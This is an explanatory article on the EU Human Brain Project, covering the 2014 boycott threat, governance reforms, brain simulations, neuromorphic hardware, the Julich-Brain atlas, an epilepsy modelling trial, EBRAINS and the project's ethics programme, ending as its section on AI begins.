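# The EU Human Brain Project and its ethics work on AI and consciousness

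## What was the Human Brain Project, and why did neuroscientists protest against it?

The Human Brain Project (HBP) was a research programme in neuroscience, brain simulation and brain-inspired computing that the European Union funded from October 2013 to September 2023. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), had promised a computer simulation of the whole human brain. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an expert review for the European Commission, reports that more than 500 researchers from 155 institutions in 19 countries took part. They never simulated a whole human brain, but they built brain atlases, simulation software and computing services, which now run as a research infrastructure called EBRAINS. A group of philosophers and social scientists inside the project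 also studied its ethics, including whether a machine could be conscious.

The project changed course largely because of a public dispute in 2014 and 2015. Nine months after the launch, 154 neuroscientists threatened a boycott. They objected to how a few people were running the project, and many also doubted that anyone knew enough about brains to build what Markram planned.

### Building a brain from its cells upwards

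Markram founded the Blue Brain Project at EPFL in 2005, with a Blue Gene supercomputer from IBM. His first target was one cortical column of a rat, a small cylinder of tissue in the neocortex (the outer layer of the mammalian brain) that many neuroscientists regard as a functional unit. Markram explained the method in a 2009 TED talk, *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*. His laboratory had spent 15 years cataloguing the types, shapes, numbers and positions of the column's neurons. The team then turned tens of thousands of these cells into three-dimensional digital models and packed the models together. The branches of the packed cells cross at millions of points, and at any crossing two cells may form a synapse, the junction through which one neuron acts on another. Real neurons connect selectively, so the modellers also need rules of connectivity, which they have to get from experiments.

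At this stage the column is only anatomy. To make it active, the modellers add equations, starting from a description of the nerve impulse that won Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley a Nobel Prize. It treats a patch of a neuron's membrane as an electrical circuit:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current arriving from elsewhere, such as through synapses. The three subtracted terms are the currents through sodium channels, through potassium channels and through a constant leak. Each g is the maximum conductance of one kind of channel, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops flowing. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and track how far the channels' gates are open; each has its own equation. If enough current comes in, the sodium gates open and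 the voltage shoots up, then the potassium gates open and bring it down again. This spike is a nerve impulse. The computer moves all the equations forward by a fraction of a millisecond, passes any impulses across the synapses, and repeats.

People call the approach "bottom-up" because nobody programs in abilities such as vision or memory. If these abilities appear at all, they must arise from the interaction of the parts.

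Markram estimated that simulating each neuron would take one laptop's worth of computing, and that the column had about 10,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, more than eight million times as many, and 100 trillion synapses. "We can do it within 10 years", he told the audience, adding that a hologram would then come to TED and talk to them. In Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015), the journalist Stefan Theil took Markram to be suggesting that the model might be conscious. The transcript is vaguer, but Markram did speak of stepping inside "the reality that is created by this machine", and a listener could easily have understood him as Theil did.

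### How the proposal won, and what the billion euros was

The Commission's Future and Emerging Technologies (FET) programme had mostly funded computing and robotics. In 2009 its officials began to plan a competition for "FET Flagships", research programmes that would each pursue one very ambitious goal for ten years at roughly €100 million a year. Theil traces the idea to industrial policy, particularly a fear of falling further behind the United States in computing. Christoph Ebell, the HBP's executive director by 2015, said to him that Markram "told them exactly what they wanted to hear". In January 2013 a jury of 25 experts, whose names the Commission refused to publish, chose the HBP and a project on the material graphene from six finalists. At least one juror was a neuroscientist, and Theil found that the rest came from other fields.

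Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who had no part in the HBP, doubted that it would have won the money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". He was speaking to Miryam Naddaf for Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023).

The claims in the grant proposal were more careful than those in the talks. Its stated aim, as Pipa and colleagues quote it, was to build a shared computing infrastructure for brain research, and only "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". So people could join the project without believing in the simulated brain, and many did. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), two neuroscientists who joined, wrote in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* that they had disagreed with some of the promises from the start. They signed up anyway because such an opportunity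 seemed unlikely to come again, and they trusted the participants to work out the details together.

The Human Brain Project's (2015) slides for its national funders split the "billion-euro" budget into €500 million from the Commission, which would pay for the "core project", and €500 million from partners. To get the partners' money, scientists around Europe were to win "partnering" grants from their own national agencies and then have the HBP's managers accept their work. The table gives the Commission's grants as planned in September 2015.

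| Phase | Dates | Planned EU grant | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up | October 2013 to 2016 | €54 million | First versions of six computing platforms; protest and mediation |
| First Specific Grant Agreement | April 2016 to March 2018 | €89 million | Platforms open to outsiders; new governance; cognitive neuroscience returns |
| Second Specific Grant Agreement | April 2018 to 2020 | €88 million | Scientists and engineers design tools jointly; simulation moves closer to data |
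| Third Specific Grant Agreement | 2020 to September 2023 | €150 million | Three research areas; platforms merge into EBRAINS |

A fifth grant of €100 million, which the slides show for 2023 to 2025, never came. In a press release that the European Office of Cyprus reposted as *Final Human Brain Project Summit*, the project put its total funding at €607 million, with €406 million of that from the EU. (Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU funding, apparently by mistake.) The four grants in the table add up to €381 million, and Naddaf reports another €25 million of EU money in 2018 for supercomputing services, which brings the total to €406 million. So the Commission seems to have paid about what it had provisionally planned for those ten years. Roughly three-quarters of the shortfall from the advertised €1 billion was partner money that never arrived.

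### The cut, the letter and the reply

In the spring of 2014, months after the launch, the HBP's leaders were writing the plan for the next phase. The executive consisted of Markram, Richard Frackowiak and the physicist Karlheinz Meier. At the end of May they dropped cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce things like decisions and emotions, from the core programme, along with eighteen laboratories. Stanislas Dehaene, who led that part, withdrew on 30 May. Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* (2014) reported that he complained of "gobbledegook" and a lack of democratic review. By Frégnac and Laurent's account, the new plan also ended research on monkeys and other non-human primates and limited most of the remaining experiments to human imaging and atlases.

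The project's executive argued that cognitive research could continue as partnering projects while the core money went into platforms that everyone would need first. But partnering projects had to find their own funding, so the people affected felt they were being forced out.

On 7 July 2014 the Commission received the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which Zachary Mainen of the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon and Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva had coordinated. The signatories wrote that many laboratories had stayed out of the project from the beginning because of its "overly narrow approach", and that the new plan narrowed it further. They expected a proper review to find substantial failures, above all in "the quality of the governance" and the consortium's openness. They wanted the Commission to name the reviewers of the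 next phase and put some of them on an outside steering committee. If it refused, they wanted it to move the money into grants for individual investigators, for example through the European Research Council. If it did neither, they would not apply for partnering projects and would urge their colleagues not to apply either.

The last threat was serious because, under the flagship model, half of the budget depended on scientists volunteering to bring money in. Frégnac and Laurent added that a boycott could leave the planned databases empty. The list grew fast, from 208 names by the end of the first day, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014), to 517 three days later, about 750 by September and eventually more than 800.

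The letter contains surprisingly little neuroscience. Bio-IT World's reporters noticed at the time that the signatories had not explained what was wrong with the project's mission, and guessed that they held a range of views on it. They all objected to how the project was managed.

The project's leaders replied publicly that the letter had "saddened" them and would divide the field, and they invited the signatories to a direct scientific exchange. The NESS (2014), a sceptics' site, quoted the opening of their reply. Markram told Nature that the critics were a minority among the participants and that the charge of secrecy was "entirely groundless". But he accepted several proposals from the HBP's own advisory boards, including an elected chair who would not also run a subproject, and three-year terms for the executive. He was more conciliatory in Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014), granting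 that the signatories had "some valid concerns" but adding that every big science project has its rebellion. Meier's computing section reported no trouble, and he suggested that biologists were perhaps less used to projects of this size than physicists.

### Did anyone know enough to build it?

Supporters of an early simulation argue that brain research is fragmented. Neuroscientists publish tens of thousands of studies a year, most of them on a single level, such as ion channels, single cells or blood flow across whole regions, and nothing forces the results to fit together. They think a detailed working model, which Markram called a Noah's Ark for data, would do so.

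The HBP planned to fill gaps in the data with predictions, because nobody could measure 100 trillion synapses one at a time. The philosophers Haueis and Slaby, in *Brain in the Shell* (2015), reconstructed the strategy from the project's planning documents. Researchers would collect selected data from mice and humans, extract general principles of brain organisation, use these to predict what no one had measured, and check the predictions wherever data existed. Markram thought he already had evidence that such principles exist. When his team varied the neurons in the model column, the individual circuit changed but the overall pattern of the wiring did not. If that holds across the brain, missing data matter much less than one would think. A running model would also let researchers manipulate processes that they can't reach in living tissue, and it might replace some animal experiments.

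Frégnac and Laurent thought the gaps were much too large for this. Nobody had a detailed connectome, a map of the connections between neurons within and across brain areas. Laboratories had no common format for their data. Worst of all, in their view, no one had formulated biological hypotheses for the simulations to test. These gaps matter because modelers have to measure or guess every conductance and synaptic strength in the membrane equation above, and a model with enough guessed values can produce brain-like activity for the wrong reasons.

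Theil reports a different objection, that copying a computer's hardware atom by atom would teach you little about its software. This seems weaker, because a copy that you can pause and alter at will is at least easier to study than the original. But you'd need to know what the software is supposed to do before you could tell whether the copy was any good. Researchers would need experiments on perception and behaviour to find out whether a simulated brain does what a real one does, so the scientific dispute and the row over the cut are the same dispute. Frégnac and Laurent wrote that feeding a simulation from a huge database, with no loop back to experimental tests, was at best a waste. Haueis and Slaby warned that if researchers come to value manipulations in the computer above those in the laboratory, they can present the lack of laboratory data for comparison as an advantage.

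Both sides compared the HBP to earlier large scientific projects. Markram often cited the Human Genome Project, which many biologists had also attacked, and Frackowiak described the HBP as a CERN for the brain. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technical obstacles, and that physicists at CERN share instruments to test carefully constructed hypotheses.

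The critics had the better argument about the timetable. Predicting the unmeasured parts of a brain from general principles was a reasonable gamble, but no one had shown that it worked beyond a tiny piece of rat cortex, and even there the evidence was weak. Blue Brain had been running for ten years before Markram's team published its full reconstruction of a piece of rat cortex in *Cell* in October 2015. The HBP dropped the whole-brain goal without trying it at full scale, so its history doesn't show whether the method would eventually have worked.

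The United States took a different approach with its BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama announced in April 2013. After similar complaints from neuroscientists, its organisers paused and let a panel of 15 experts define the programme through a year of public workshops. The panel chose to focus on new tools for recording and stimulating neurons. Theil writes that many teams compete for the grants through ordinary peer review, and that their work doesn't have to serve a central model.

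### The mediation and the end of the three-man executive

Philippe Gillet of EPFL became president of the HBP's board of directors in September 2014. That autumn the board set up a mediation committee led by Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany. Its 27 members came from inside and outside the project, and one of them, Peter Dayan of University College London, had signed the open letter. Even with insiders on the committee, only two members dissented from its 53-page report of March 2015, which Theil describes as agreeing with the critics "almost point by point".

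The committee found that Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, and therefore how money was distributed among 112 institutions. Some of that money went to projects belonging to Markram and several other board members. Markram also sat on every advisory board and, in the committee's words, "reports to them at the same time", so he was advising himself. Dayan told Theil that he could not remember a project of this size being so badly managed.

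The mediators called the project "visionary" but "overly ambitious" about simulating the whole brain and about benefits for health, according to passages in the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015). They wanted the project to cut its activities and set goals it could reach in the time it had. They also asked for open calls to bring in outside researchers, and for cognitive and systems neuroscience (the study of how whole circuits and regions work) to return to the core. *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (Bio-IT World, 2015) reported that they recommended breaking the simulation into smaller problems. Like Dayan and Mainen, they fully supported the computing platforms.

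The committee also foresaw funding problems. EU funding was shrinking while the scientific goals were expanding, and national agencies were reluctant to join, according to Research Professional News. The final accounts support the concern about national agencies.

The Commission published its own review a few days before the mediators finished. In its slides for the funders, the HBP presents this review as a positive verdict. Bob Grant, in *Human Brain Project Reviewed* (2015), summed it up as an order to reform or die. These accounts probably differ because, according to Theil, the reviewers were much less explicit than the mediators about the governance problems but still required changes.

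By then the board had already voted, on 26 February 2015, to disband the executive, as Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) noted. In March it adopted the mediators' recommendations. A governing board of 22 members took over. A working group that included the heads of CERN and the European Space Agency designed a permanent structure, which divided power among a stakeholder board, a directorate and a board of scientific leaders, with outside advisers on science and on ethics. Every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years. The project held an open call for cognitive and systems neuroscience in the summer of 2015 and chose four projects, worth €8 million in total.

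In September 2015, when the new strategic plan had still not appeared, Mainen told Science|Business that things had gone "in the right direction but may not go far enough" (*Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*, 2015). Ebell told Theil that Markram had meanwhile stopped coming to internal meetings. Theil also reports that Markram's management had ordered him not to speak to the press.

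Katrin Amunts, a neuroanatomist at Jülich who maps the human brain, served as scientific research director from 2016 to 2023. The top management changed several more times before 2020, but descriptions of the project stayed close to the title of a 2016 paper by Amunts, Ebell and colleagues, *The Human Brain Project: Creating a European Research Infrastructure to Decode the Human Brain*. The documentary *In Silico* (2020) is a good record of how the project's original promise gave way to more modest ones. Its director, Noah Hutton, began filming Markram's team in 2009 and continued for the ten years that Markram had given himself. Markram did not accept the critics' view of what had happened. He told Naddaf in 2023 that some neuroscientists were "not ready to be united under a single vision".

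## What did the project build, and what remains of it?

The largest model that Markram's team built cell by cell represents part of a young rat's cortex. It has 4.2 million neurons, about one for every 20,000 in a human brain. Other HBP researchers simulated whole human brains, but only by leaving out individual cells.

### How large the detailed simulations became

Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and simulation of neocortical microcircuitry*, presented the first full version of the simulated rat tissue. It represented 0.29 cubic millimetres of the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, with about 31,000 digital neurons of 207 types and about 37 million synapses. The simulation reproduced a range of laboratory results, although the modellers had not tuned its parameters to match them. They found that physiological conditions could switch the network abruptly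 from a synchronous state, in which neurons fire together, to an asynchronous one. They proposed that operating near this transition lets the cortex process information in different ways.

A model about 140 times larger came out in January 2026. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, filled eight regions of the rat's somatosensory cortex with neurons from a pool of 1,017 reconstructions, choosing cells whose branches fitted the local anatomy. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, then simulated activity in the model. Their software divides each neuron into many short compartments, each with its own membrane equation.

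A model like this has so many adjustable numbers that its builders could make it match almost any recording. Isbister and colleagues therefore never changed a number to improve the behaviour of the whole network once they had fitted it to measurements at one level, such as the strength of a single synapse. That left ten free parameters, all describing input from parts of the brain that the model lacks. They recreated five published experiments on rodents, but they had also used two of these to calibrate the model, so those two aren't independent tests. One of their new predictions is that neurons in deeper layers fire more in step with each other, because non-random wiring patterns are more common there.

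The wiring is the more interesting test, because the HBP's strategy depended on predicting connections that nobody had measured. Reimann and colleagues predicted local synapses mainly from where the branches of neighbouring cells come close together, and compared the result with a wiring diagram from electron microscopy. They found no sign that excitatory neurons need any further rule, and the prediction also worked for one large class of inhibitory neurons. It failed for two other inhibitory classes, which connect more selectively. So general principles seem to account for much of the local wiring, but not all of it. The team had picked this region for its wealth of data but still had to borrow some measurements from mice, adult animals and other parts of the cortex.

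Blue Brain had its own money, mostly from the Swiss government, so the HBP can claim only part of the credit for these models. Destexhe, a founding member of the HBP, criticised the documentary for presenting the HBP as purely Markram's creation. He considered the HBP and Blue Brain very different in scope (*In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, 2021).

Modellers at Jülich took in more of the brain by simplifying the cell. They reduce a neuron to a single point:

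τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

In a simplified model neuron, the voltage V drifts back to its resting value V_rest over a time τ, while incoming current I, multiplied by the membrane's resistance R, pushes it up. When V crosses a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. The model leaves out the neuron's branches and ion channels. EBRAINS describes a Jülich model of one hemisphere of the human cortex built from such neurons. Scientific American reports that HBP researchers used microscopy images to generate another large reconstruction, a map of the CA1 region of the hippocampus, which matters for memory.

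| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Human-brain neurons per model neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat cortex, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | 2.8 million |
| Rat cortex, 2026 | 4.2 million | 14.2 billion | 20,000 |
| CA1 map | 5 million | 40 billion | 17,000 |
| Human cortical hemisphere, point neurons | 3.5 million | 42 billion | 25,000 |
| Actual human brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1 |

Computing power may soon stop being the main obstacle. According to Futurism's *Computer Brain*, a Jülich team under Markus Diesmann has shown that the supercomputer JUPITER could run a network of 20 billion simple spiking neurons, the number in the human cortex. But most of the network's connections would be guesses, so it wouldn't be a copy of anyone's cortex, and the critics' complaint about missing data applies equally to it.

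### Two computers with brain-like circuits

Ordinary supercomputers are slow at simulating brain cells. According to Pipa and colleagues, simulating one second of activity in a large network usually takes several minutes and draws up to megawatts of power. That speed is too slow for studying how a network learns over days. The HBP therefore supported two neuromorphic computers, which use hardware that works more like a network of neurons. The two machines had very different designs.

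SpiNNaker, in Manchester, is a digital machine with about a million small processors, each running ordinary software for a group of neurons. Every millisecond, each processor updates its neurons' equations. If a neuron fires, the processor sends a tiny message that contains little more than that neuron's address. The network copies the message to every processor that holds a connected neuron, and the receiving processor looks up the strength of the synapse and adds the input. The machine simulates neurons at biological speed, which makes it suitable for controlling robots. Users can change the neuron model by rewriting the software. *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex* (Sharp, Petersen and Furber, 2014) describes an early test that simulated 50,000 neurons and 50 million synapses on prototypes with a thousand processors.

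BrainScaleS, in Heidelberg, models each neuron with an analogue circuit instead of calculating its voltage. A capacitor stores charge and other components let it leak away, so the circuit's voltage rises and falls roughly as the membrane equation describes. The speed depends on the ratio of capacitance to conductance. The designers made this ratio so small that the circuits run about 10,000 times faster than a brain, and a day of biological time takes less than nine seconds. But users can't change the type of neuron built into the silicon, and they have to correct for small manufacturing differences between circuits. One silicon wafer carries 448 chips. Pipa and colleagues give a capacity of 512 neurons and 115,000 synapses, presumably for each chip, which would make about 230,000 neurons per wafer.

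Several groups competed to run the same benchmark at the speed of real tissue. The benchmark models the cortex under one square millimetre of surface, with 77,169 point neurons and some 300 million synapses. SpiNNaker was the first to reach that speed. Others later matched it with newer technology, and *neuroAIx-Framework* reports a run 20 times faster than real tissue.

In brain-inspired learning, the best-known result is an algorithm called e-prop. When a network makes a mistake, the cause may be a spike that occurred much earlier. The standard training method stores the whole run and works backwards through it to find out which connections to blame, and brains almost certainly can't do that. With e-prop, each synapse keeps a fading record of its own recent contribution, and the network combines this with an error signal as it goes along:

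ΔW_ji = −η Σ_t L_j(t) e_ji(t)

W_ji is the strength of the synapse from neuron i to neuron j, e_ji is the synapse's record, L_j is the error signal that reaches neuron j, and η sets the size of each step. The result only approximates the standard method, because it ignores some of a spike's later effects through other neurons. But everything it needs is available at the synapse at the time, so it suits neuromorphic chips well.

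Both machines were older than the HBP. The project's main contributions were the software that let outsiders use them and support for a second generation of each. SpiNNcloud Systems, a Dresden company, now sells SpiNNaker2 and has pilot projects with BMW and Infineon.

### The Julich-Brain atlas

The atlas is probably the HBP's most solid scientific product. Amunts's group slices post-mortem brains into sections 20 micrometres thick, stains the cell bodies, scans the sections and reassembles them in three dimensions. Changes in the density and layering of cells mark the borders between brain areas. Because these borders vary slightly from person to person, the group maps several brains, aligns them to a common template and calculates how often each point falls within a given area, which the atlas reports as a probability.

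The atlas contains more than 200 of these maps. It also contains BigBrain, a reconstruction of one person's brain at nearly the resolution of single cells, and it links to data on nerve fibres, receptors and gene activity. HBP scientists used it to identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. The atlas divides the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, into two areas. Pipa and colleagues compared 73 people with depression to 73 healthy people and report that the inner area on the left distinguished the groups best, which a researcher with a coarser map would have missed.

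The atlas doesn't contain the wiring diagram that Frégnac and Laurent found missing in 2014. For connections across the whole brain, it relies on scans of 78 living people, which show bundles of fibres but not single synapses. The work has continued since the HBP ended. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes CytoNet, an AI model that Amunts, Christian Schiffer and their colleagues trained on images of 21 post-mortem brains to analyse cell structure.

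### Fitting a model brain to a patient

The Virtual Brain simulates a whole human brain by treating each region as one unit. It can't represent thinking, but some medical uses don't require that. Epilepsy surgeons, for example, try to remove the area where seizures start, but they often fail to find all of it. According to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, around 40% of patients with drug-resistant epilepsy still have seizures after surgery, a figure that has barely improved in 50 years.

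Viktor Jirsa's team in Marseille builds a model for each patient, which they call a Virtual Epileptic Patient. They divide an MRI scan of the patient's brain into regions and use a second type of scan, which follows water along nerve fibres, to estimate how strongly the regions connect. Each region gets equations that can produce a seizure. In simplified form:

dx_i/dt = f(x_i, c_i) + K Σ_j w_ij (x_j − x_i)

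Here x_i is the activity of region i, w_ij is the strength of its connection with region j, K scales all the connections together, and c_i describes how easily region i starts a seizure. The scans supply the connections, but no scan shows c_i, so the team estimates it from seizures recorded by electrodes that surgeons have already placed inside the brain. The software starts with a range of plausible values, simulates seizures from them, and gives more weight to values that produce seizures like the recorded ones. The regions with the highest estimated excitability are the suspected source. The team can then delete regions from the model to see whether the seizures would stop.

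They first tried this on the records of 53 past patients. About 60% of the regions that the model flagged were also on the doctors' list. That agreement is only modest evidence, because both the model and the doctors relied on the electrode recordings. The results from the 25 patients who had had surgery are stronger evidence. In those who became seizure-free, surgeons had left only about 3% of what the model flagged. In those who still had seizures, they had left 41%. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* gives the obvious interpretation, that the leftover regions were probably causing the seizures. Alternatively, the patients who still had seizures may have had more widespread epilepsy, which would make the model flag more regions and also make surgery less likely to work.

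Only a trial can distinguish between these explanations. The EPINOV trial began in June 2019 at 11 French centres and has 356 participants. *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software (VEP)*, its registry entry, describes a design in which patients are randomly assigned to have their surgeons either see the model's results or plan the operation without them. The surgeons inevitably know which group a patient is in, because the treatment being tested is information given to them.

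Jirsa told MedicalExpo that recruitment and treatment were complete and that the team was waiting to see whether patients went a year without seizures, which counts as success. At a meeting in December 2025, his colleague Huifang Wang presented two cases, and in one of them the model indicated that a smaller operation would have been enough. EBRAINS expected the evaluation to end in late 2026, with the analysis to follow. As of early December 2026, there is no published comparison of the two groups, so nobody knows yet whether the models help patients. Even if they do, VB-Tech, the company developing a commercial version, will need further clinical tests before hospitals can use it.

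### EBRAINS, Blue Brain and the other platforms

The remaining platforms had mixed success.

| Platform | What it did | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Neurorobotics | Connected brain models to real or virtual robots, so that a model could act and sense the results | Useful experiments, such as a model cerebellum steering a robot arm, but weak links to the rest of the project |
| Medical informatics | Sent analysis software to hospitals so that patient data could stay where they were | Limited use; smaller platforms with one kind of data seem to work better |
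| Fenix | Joined supercomputing centres in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Switzerland | Now the computing layer of EBRAINS |
| Neuroinformatics | Catalogued data, models and software in a searchable Knowledge Graph | More than 1,000 datasets and about 70,000 searches in 2024 |

The HBP also ran an education programme, with more than 90 events and over 5,000 participants.

EBRAINS is now a non-profit association in Brussels that offers these tools, the atlas and the simulators to researchers through free accounts. It nearly lost its EU funding in March 2023, when the Commission turned down its application for €38 million, but the Commission reopened the call in June after talks with the HBP. EBRAINS received the grant in January 2024, and it runs until 2026. In the first progress report, CORDIS's *EBRAINS 2.0*, the consortium stresses neurological and psychiatric illness in an ageing society,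 which is far from the original pitch. Pipa and colleagues think that EBRAINS will need more public support to grow and must become easier to use to attract private customers.

When the HBP ended, EBRAINS had 11 national nodes and 8,475 users from about 1,500 institutions, and it has since passed 10,000 users. Regular use is probably much lower, since the human atlas, one of its most popular tools, had about 1,500 different users a month in 2024.

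Blue Brain closed in December 2024, after almost 20 years. By then, its stated aim was to build a digital mouse brain. Its software is freely available, and a new non-profit, the Open Brain Institute, took over its models and tools and offers them online as virtual laboratories.

### How reviewers judged the results

EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* calls the conclusion of the Commission's final review "strongly positive", and the summary by Pipa and colleagues supports that description. They credit the HBP with over 3,000 publications, 12 start-ups and a new style of collaborative neuroscience. Two of the companies they single out develop implants, one to restore movement after spinal injuries and the other to give blind people rudimentary sight. The project also exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS.

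Their chapters on individual fields are much less positive than the summary. They found "no major breakthroughs" in the early cognitive research. They described the work on brain-inspired AI as fragmented, with little of it available through EBRAINS, and found no successful overall strategy in robotics.

Scientists who weren't working for the Commission made the same complaint more bluntly. Frégnac told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theorist who left the HBP after signing the open letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and didn't see one. Frégnac criticised the project's strategy at length in *Flagship Afterthoughts* (Frégnac, 2023). In a passage that NeuroPSI's *Le projet européen The Human Brain Project aurait-il pu mieux faire ?* reproduces, he warns readers not to take the article as an evaluation of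 the platforms, which he hadn't used.

The HBP also had defenders outside the project. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, called EBRAINS a valuable tool and thought it reasonable for a large project to gather data without a grand hypothesis. Wang and Kreyer (2023), in *Despite scientific squabbles, the decade-long Human Brain Project benefited neuroscience collaboration*, saw the project's main benefit in how researchers worked together.

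Much of this disagreement is about what the money was for. The HBP built infrastructure that people use, though fewer than one might hope for €607 million. It did worse as an attempt to understand the brain. *The coming decade of digital brain research* lists findings on learning, vision, sleep, navigation and language, but it's hard to point to one that changed how neuroscientists in general think about the brain. Nobody can say whether the individual grants that the 2014 protesters suggested instead would have produced more.

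Some newer projects still aim to build a digital brain, but take nearly the opposite approach. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, funded by private donors. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), published in The Transmitter, reports that researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. Markram wanted to assemble the cells and see what activity emerged, whereas the Stanford team will start from the activity and use the model to find patterns in it, without needing to know how individual neurons are wired. The drawback is that their model could predict a person's brain scans very well without working anything like a brain, and they would still need other experiments to learn which cells and connections produce the activity.

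## How did the ethics programme work, and what did it say about AI?

In 2011, two years before the HBP began, neuroscientists, philosophers and social scientists met at the Collège de France in Paris to plan its work on ethics and society. They wanted ethicists to check that the scientists followed the rules, and also to do their own research inside the project with a share of its budget. The neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux chaired the meeting. He and the philosopher Kathinka Evers of Uppsala University then became the first leaders of the Ethics and Society subproject. In their preface to *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (Bitsch, 2023), an anthology mostly by members of the programme, they stress that neuroscientists had helped propose the ethics work.

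Evers also led the research in philosophy and neuroethics, the study of ethical and conceptual questions about brain science. Nikolas Rose ran the Foresight Lab at King's College London, which tried to anticipate how the project's research might affect society. Bernd Stahl of De Montfort University in Leicester managed ethics compliance, and Lars Klüver of the Danish Board of Technology organised public engagement.

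Evers estimates that social science and the humanities received about 5% of the HBP's budget, and that a quarter of this went to philosophy and neuroethics. These shares of the EU's €406 million would be about €20 million and €5 million.

In April 2020 the HBP replaced its twelve subprojects with nine work packages. One of them, led by Lise Bitsch and Arleen Salles, covered responsible research, and some of the philosophers and engagement staff moved into the scientific work packages. Evers and Bitsch call the change "a sign of success" in their introduction to a list of the programme's publications (Human Brain Project, 2023). It brought ethicists closer to the scientists, but the Foresight Lab's part in the project also ended in 2020.

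Evers claims in the anthology that other large brain programmes, including the American one, have ethics rules and advisory boards but no dedicated ethics research. This was no longer true of the United States, where the National Institutes of Health has awarded neuroethics research grants through the BRAIN Initiative since 2017. Evers cites an article from the start of that year, so the claim may have gone out of date. The list of publications contains a more defensible version of the claim, that only the HBP made such research part of its core from the beginning. American neuroethicists compete for separate grants, which probably makes them more independent of the scientists they study but gives them less access to those scientists.

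### How the four steps worked for dual use

Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) is an EU policy approach in which researchers consider the social effects of their work while doing it. The HBP used a British version with four steps. Researchers anticipate what their work could lead to, reflect on its aims and assumptions, engage with people outside their field, and act on what they have learned.

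These steps don't specify which issues to look at. Early on, the team considered drawing up a "laundry list" of the ethical problems it expected. Stahl recalls that opponents won by arguing that the number of possible problems might be infinite. But the EU's ethics reviewers kept asking what the problems were, so the team drew a map of them. By 2023 Stahl had come to favour the list, because ethical issues change slowly and old lists are a good guide to new projects.

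The team set out its shared positions in three papers called Opinions. The first, in 2017, dealt with data protection. At meetings in 2016, citizens had asked the project to tell them who used their data and to keep it from profit-making third parties, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *EU citizens want to be informed of the use of their personal data* (2017). The Foresight Lab similarly found that people broadly supported medical research with their data, but less so if the benefits would go to private owners.

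The second Opinion, on dual use, best illustrates all four steps. EU rules restricted the HBP to civil applications, but an army or a police force can still use what a civil project publishes.

To anticipate concerns, the Foresight Lab held workshops with the scientists and engineers whose work seemed most likely to raise them. Together they wrote scenarios, close to science fiction, about how someone might use particular technologies. One worry was what outsiders could do with open-access supercomputers. The lab found that many of the researchers were already concerned about such uses.

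The lab decided that the usual division between civilian and military research was inadequate, because armies and civil bodies can fund the same work and a government can misuse brain research without involving its army. After consulting citizens and outside experts over several years, it defined "dual use of concern" in its 2018 Opinion as covering political, security, intelligence and military uses that could "threaten the peace, health, safety, security and well-being of citizens". The definition also includes research that people carry out "without responsible regard to such potential uses", so research can be of concern merely because nobody thought about how others might misuse it.

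The HBP quickly set up a project-wide working group to evaluate its own research and spread the recommendations, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *Responsible use of brain research and super computing technologies*. The group met every two months. Most of its members were also ethics rapporteurs, scientists who linked their own work package with the ethics team. Each work package kept a one-page list of its ethical issues and updated it every year after a meeting with the ethics director and the outside Ethics Advisory Board.

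The last of these lists, in Guerrero's *Overview of ethical issues across the HBP* (2023), suggests that the project had little power to prevent misuse of anything it had released. The neurorobotics team had published its software under an open-source licence, which doesn't let it forbid military use, so it added a disclaimer to its website. It also called for a policy on the conflict between preventing misuse and open science, which RRI itself promotes. Users of the neuromorphic computers must sign an agreement that rules out dual use of concern. But the SpiNNaker boards were funded by a British grant outside the HBP with no such restriction, so future buyers may not face one. Many researchers working on brain-inspired learning and robotics thought their work too fundamental to raise clear ethical problems.

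### What the programme said about AI

Stahl admits that AI was not "on the radar" early on. The Foresight Lab came closest to covering it, with a 2016 report on future computing and robotics, but most of the programme's work on AI dates from 2019 or later.

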